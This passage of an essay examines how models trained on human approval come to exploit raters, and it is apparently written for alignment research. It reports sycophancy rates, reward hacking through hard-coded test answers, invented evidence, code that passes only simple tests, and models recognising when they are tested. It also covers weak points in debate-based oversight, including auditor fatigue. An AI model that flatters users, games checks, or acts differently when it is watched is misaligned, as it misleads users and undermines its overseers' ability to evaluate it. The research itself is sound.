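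The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a supportive reply than after a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
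| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism but 50% after support. A warmer tone did not change their judgement of the conflict. Neither did telling them that a human had written the reply, although they trusted it more when they believed this. The replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

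People rated the supportive adviser modestly higher, although it made them less likely to make amends. Based on the confidence interval for the live chats, a randomly chosen user of the supportive chatbot would give it a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical one would give theirs about 59% of the time. If raters' choices followed the same pattern, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a supportive response nearly 40-fold.

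The experiments had no neutral adviser because participants tended to read neutral replies as support, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from harsh criticism. A chatbot told to find fault isn't giving honest advice either. In the live chats, no independent judge had assessed the conflict, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

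Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. In these results, people discussing their own conflicts preferred support no more strongly than people imagining one. This doesn't properly test the conjecture, because the live chats differed in too many other ways and the conjecture was about factual misconceptions, not conflicts.

### Sycophancy in current models

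Developers have reduced sycophancy since 2025, by their own measures. On an OpenAI test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and the two main versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4, according to Wizwand's benchmark table *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. The research note *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

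The most informative figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's study of real conversations with Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

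Anthropic used these findings to prepare training data for later models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved in other areas too. Developers can thus reduce an exploit substantially once they know where it occurs.

The 9% is not comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because they selected posts where the user was probably wrong, while many of the people who asked Claude for guidance may have been right. Companies also use different prompts and classifiers, so readers can use the figures to track one company's progress but not to rank companies.

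Making a model less agreeable can also make it too negative. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 still gives longer and more detailed replies than is desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

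Low rates in tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. Measurements from real conversations, like Anthropic's, avoid much of this problem, but they are only available after release.

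### Exploits that nobody reports

Release checks now cover sycophancy because enough users noticed the flattery in their own conversations and complained. A convincing factual error of the kind Wen and colleagues studied gives users no reason to complain, and someone who receives bad advice may never connect it with the outcome. Evidence from deployed systems therefore shows which weaknesses training exploited and people recognised, but not how many it exploited unnoticed or left alone.

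Tests can also miss an exploit because it is rare. If a model misleads people in one conversation in a thousand, a test with 300 prompts has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, the model would mislead about half a million people a week.

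## Scoring the forecasts against the exploits on record

The table compares nine documented exploits with the four sources that might have predicted them. "Before" means someone stated the forecast before the exploit was first documented in a trained or optimised model. "After" means the source fits the exploit only in retrospect. A level 2 forecast names a family of exploits, and a level 3 forecast names a specific behaviour. The table leaves out level 1, the forecast that some exploit will appear, because theory predicts that for every row.

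| Exploit | Bias catalogue | Choice model | Preference data | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Level 3, after | No | Level 3, after | Level 2, before |
| Flattery | Level 3, after | No | No | Level 2, before |
| Length and formatting | Predicts both directions | No | Level 3, after | No |
| Confident tone | Level 3, after | No | Level 3, at the same time | No |
| Invented evidence | Level 3, after | No | No | Level 2, before |
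| Passing only simple tests | No | No | No | Level 2, after |
| Unreadable code | Predicts the opposite | No | No | Level 2, after |
| Targeting susceptible users | No | No | No | Level 2, after |
| Dense unverified claims | Level 3, before, among several | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Theory gets credit for predicting agreement and flattery because Ajeya Cotra warned of sycophancy in 2021, a year before anyone measured it. It also gets credit for predicting invented evidence because Lang and colleagues had shown that a policy gains by making a rater overestimate its work, and inventing evidence is one way to do that. Preference data get no credit for predicting flattery because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people were indifferent to open praise.

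No source reached level 4 for any of the nine exploits. The catalogue reached level 3 for more of them than any other source, but it predated the result only for dense claims, where it listed several techniques without ranking them.

The column for choice models is empty mostly because nobody has fitted one to raters reading a series of written answers. Researchers have built these models for games and gambles, where they produced level 4 forecasts, such as a predicted target rate of 76% that turned out to be 70% with real players.

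The most specific forecast available before training was that programs would pass easy tests and fail hard ones. It came from a pilot study, not included in the table, in which Wen and colleagues watched their evaluators work.

### Did preference training cause the agreement?

Training on approval may not have caused most of the sycophancy that counts in the catalogue's favor in the agreement row. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One early stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers. Across three tests, the models were on average as sycophantic after that stage as they were when finished. The next stage, training on preferences, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

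The results vary by type of sycophancy. On a test of whether models echo the user's opinions, SmolLM3 rose from 71% to 92% during supervised fine-tuning and stayed there. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, all three models became less sycophantic during the same stage. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning was on the opinion test, where OLMo 3 went from 82% to 94% during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

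These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. The models learned from stored comparisons, not from live ratings like those OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. Some of the example answers may also have come from older chatbots trained on approval. And a model that already agrees 92% of the time has little room to agree more, as the p(1 − p) rule of Shapira and colleagues implies. Still, a forecaster may be wrong to infer from a model's sycophancy that reinforcement learning found a weakness in its raters. Comparing the model with its reference policy would settle the question, but most studies of released chatbots can't do that.

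### Misses in both directions

Anchoring, decoys and loss aversion are among the best-known entries in the catalogue, but none of the experiments or incidents behind the table involves exploiting them. This is only weak evidence that training doesn't lead models to exploit these biases, because few researchers have looked. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that anchoring and context effects, which include decoys, contaminate the feedback used to train production systems. They complain that researchers have rarely applied the literature on these biases to judgements of open-ended text.

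One of the workshop's four questions is what human feedback measures. The proposal reports no measurements of its own, so its claim about contamination is a plausible inference from other kinds of judgement.

An anchoring exploit would also be easy to overlook, because a number mentioned before an estimate looks like ordinary content. To find one, a researcher could count how often a policy mentions a number shortly before a wrong estimate, and compare the count before and after training. If the count rose, the researcher could delete those numbers and see whether raters accepted fewer of the wrong estimates.

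The catalogue has no obvious entry for code that passes only simple tests, and its entry for fluency suggests that models would write readable code, whereas the exploit on record was unreadable code. Both exploits depend on how raters check code and how much of it they can follow. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe five weak points in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, and their values differ and conflict. People also have limited attention, reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and can't always verify work that takes more expertise than they have. The catalogue mostly covers biased judgement. Limited attention affected the evaluators who stopped after two or three tests, and limited expertise affected those who couldn't follow the code. People who had 20 seconds to check each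 claim in a political conversation were also short of attention, whatever biases they had.

The workshop proposal's catalogue includes satisficing, which means settling for the first option that seems good enough. Someone who approves a program after two simple tests is arguably doing that. But knowing about satisficing wouldn't have let a developer predict how many tests these evaluators would write or which inputs they would avoid, and the forecast depended on those details.

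### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Satisficing is easy to suggest once the exploit is known. Hindsight bias, the tendency after learning an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was, can affect anyone who matches exploits to biases. A long list of biases makes the problem worse.

Suppose each of eleven biases has an independent 20% chance of seeming to fit any given behaviour, whether or not the bias contributed to it. At least one bias will then seem to fit 91% of behaviours. If the catalogue did explain exploits, every exploit would match at least one bias, so finding a match raises the odds that the catalogue explains them by only about a tenth. The full catalogue has far more than eleven entries, and some of them predict opposite behaviours, so a match could be even weaker evidence than this.

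The table's second problem is that it lists only exploits that occurred. To calculate how often a source is right, we also need the forecasts that failed. Earlier, the catalogue yielded eleven predicted exploits. About five have a fairly clear counterpart on record: agreement, appeals to authority, confident tone, compliments and omissions. The present record is compatible with any hit rate from 45%, if a proper search found none of the other six, to 100%, if it found them all.

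Failed forecasts rarely get published because there is little to write about when a behaviour doesn't appear. A developer who expects training to make a model's alarming warnings more common, but sees no change, will probably move on to the next problem.

### A fair test

Fixing the forecasts before training starts avoids both problems. The organisers could list 40 behaviours, including some that nobody expects to increase. Each forecaster would then publish the probability that each behaviour will become more common among the wrong answers raters accept. One forecaster might work only from the catalogue, another from preference data, and another from watching raters check answers.

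The tasks would need known correct answers, and the policy would need enough information to find them, which it lacked in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment. One group would supply the ratings for training and another would judge the results. The people who count the behaviours shouldn't know which outputs came from the trained policy, since their expectations might bias the counts.

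The Brier score is a standard way to mark such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives four behaviours probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first and third become more common:

Brier score = (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1²) / 4 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.225

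Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, so the forecaster did slightly better than someone with no information. Four questions are far too few to show skill, though. The score would have been 0.125 if the behaviour forecast at 0.3 had not appeared, or 0.375 if the one forecast at 0.8 had not.

Always saying 0.5 is also too easy to beat when most behaviours on the list don't grow. If only 22% of them do, a person who says 0.22 every time scores about 0.17 without knowing anything about any particular behaviour. A tougher baseline would be to predict that whatever grew in the last training run will grow again. Practitioners with records of earlier trials made the best forecasts of nudges' effects, so a psychologist might find this rule hard to beat.

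The test would need several training runs as well as many behaviours. One exploit can displace another, as fabricated evidence displaced agreement in the earlier worked example, so 40 behaviours in a single run aren't 40 independent results.

### The closest studies so far

No published study appears to have combined registered forecasts, real raters and reinforcement learning. Three studies from 2026 have done parts of it.

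In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions about supervised fine-tuning. Each asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a specific fault, such as sycophancy or deception. They developed their forecaster on 12 weaker models and scored it on five stronger ones, using datasets it had not seen.

Leading language models did poorly when they read a sample of the data and stated a probability. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, they ranked the two correctly 48% to 65% of the time. The best method reached 80%. In that method, a language model inspected the data and rated how coherently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined those ratings with how often the fault had appeared in other training runs and how often the model being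 trained already showed it.

This method had a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the cases came true, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The improvement over that baseline is real but modest. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, received the same four signals without the formula. It ranked cases almost as well, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the 22% baseline. Good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, and a developer deciding whether to go ahead with a run needs both. The study involved no raters and measured faults with multiple-choice questions.

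In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used reinforcement learning and produced a level 4 forecast. They gave models programming problems with a known loophole, such as rewarding the model for passing tests it wrote itself. Their simulator tracks the probability that a model will answer each problem with a correct program, a hack or something else. It learns from small training runs how each sampled output changes those probabilities, then predicts the step at which half of all outputs will be hacks in a run that hasn't happened yet.

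The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a small model, predicted the typical takeover step for a larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates based on five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, because the step varies a lot from run to run. Using the simulator to choose the order of the training problems delayed the takeover by 97% on average.

A higher initial rate of hacking did not always mean that hacking became dominant sooner. In a version where models could see the example tests, programs that hard-coded the expected answers were initially much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but they still came to dominate. A forecaster who looked only at the most common fault in the reference policy would have predicted the wrong fault.

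SimHack needs a known exploit that can be detected automatically, and its reward came from automatic tests. Nobody has tried the approach with human ratings, where a simulator would also have to model how raters' verdicts vary.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used preference data to cover many more behaviours. They ran the preferred and rejected answers from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, through a language model and recorded which of its internal features were more active for the preferred answers. They predicted that training would strengthen those features. They then trained the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measured what changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9) for features measured across the dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds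 of prompt.

The method found behaviours that nobody would have thought to list. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the research, reports that one group of pairs trained the model to write enthusiastic stories in which fish die from the smell of people passing gas in a pond. Another group trained it to offer more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. The data can therefore indicate at least one form of invented evidence, which the table's record of earlier studies doesn't show.

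Goodfire also reports a failed forecast. The researchers expected training to make the model more sycophantic overall, but their tests showed roughly no change. Sycophancy increased only in narrow contexts, notably in reply to nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which the trained model praised. Anyone relying on the catalogue would probably have made the same mistake, since nothing in it singles out such physics questions.

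Goodfire sells tools based on this method, and the fish and physics examples are selected ones. The 58% is a better guide to how well the method handles such narrow behaviours, because it includes misses as well as hits. The method also can't determine whether a preference is an error. It would predict an increase in invented links in the same way as an increase in real ones, so someone still has to click on the links to check them.

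### Designing oversight for unknown errors

If forecasts are this uncertain, it may be safer to design oversight that works even when nobody knows where people go wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) develops this idea for debates in which one AI model, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. People answer the small questions that the argument ultimately depends on. The paper assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of these questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

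The protocol lets Bob overrule the human answers to any questions it chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors, no matter which questions they affected.

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 1,000 answers. He can defeat any claim that depends on a single answer, but a claim supported by 5,000 separate answers can survive because at least 4,000 would still support it. The protocol needs no list of biases, so it also protects against errors that psychologists haven't described. However, it rejects true claims that rest on one judgement.

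In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asks which questions have arguments robust enough to win, and offers an analogy from computing in which very few questions would. Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving replies that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop making progress and then lower it a little, though Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing". The safety margin would then depend on how high ε can go before debates stall, rather than on how often people are actually wrong.

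The human error rate ε also depends on which questions come up. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer toward those questions. If half the questions in a debate came from that 1%, people would get about half of the debate's questions wrong. Irving raises this problem and points out that developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask. Developers would still have to assume or measure an error rate for those questions. A small ε is hardest to defend for tasks without clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, later argued that human judgement is systematically flawed on such tasks.

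In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving works, treats human error as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead imperfect or self-interested participants to a good collective result. AISI asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident raters, pooled several raters' verdicts, let raters discuss a case, or gave them more time. Raters might also question the model or get help from weaker AI systems, though they could ignore that help or follow it uncritically.

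None of these measures requires forecasting the policy's behaviour, but whether they help depends on how raters fail. Suppose eleven people judge an answer independently and the majority decides. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, so pooling makes their shared error worse. Weighting votes by confidence can also backfire if the raters fooled by the answer are the most confident. More time helps a rater who hasn't reached the decisive paragraph, but may do little for one who can't follow the code.

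A developer therefore needs to know for which kinds of answers raters do worse than chance. In reply to Irving's essay, Roger Dearnaley similarly argues that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. A single error rate doesn't capture this variation, although much of it could be measured.

Irving's proposal allows for such measurements. Irving reserves the protocol for errors that nobody has located and hopes that other methods can deal with the rest. Each weakness that researchers find and correct lowers the ε that the protocol has to tolerate, which lets Alice prove more true claims.

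AISI's agenda notes that people who audit an AI system's actions may find it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure when almost everything they see is fine. The adversary in the go/no-go game exploited the same weakness, and choice models might help to measure it. If auditors' miss rates rise over a session, a developer could measure the increase and set ε based on how auditors perform at the end of a shift, when they are tired.
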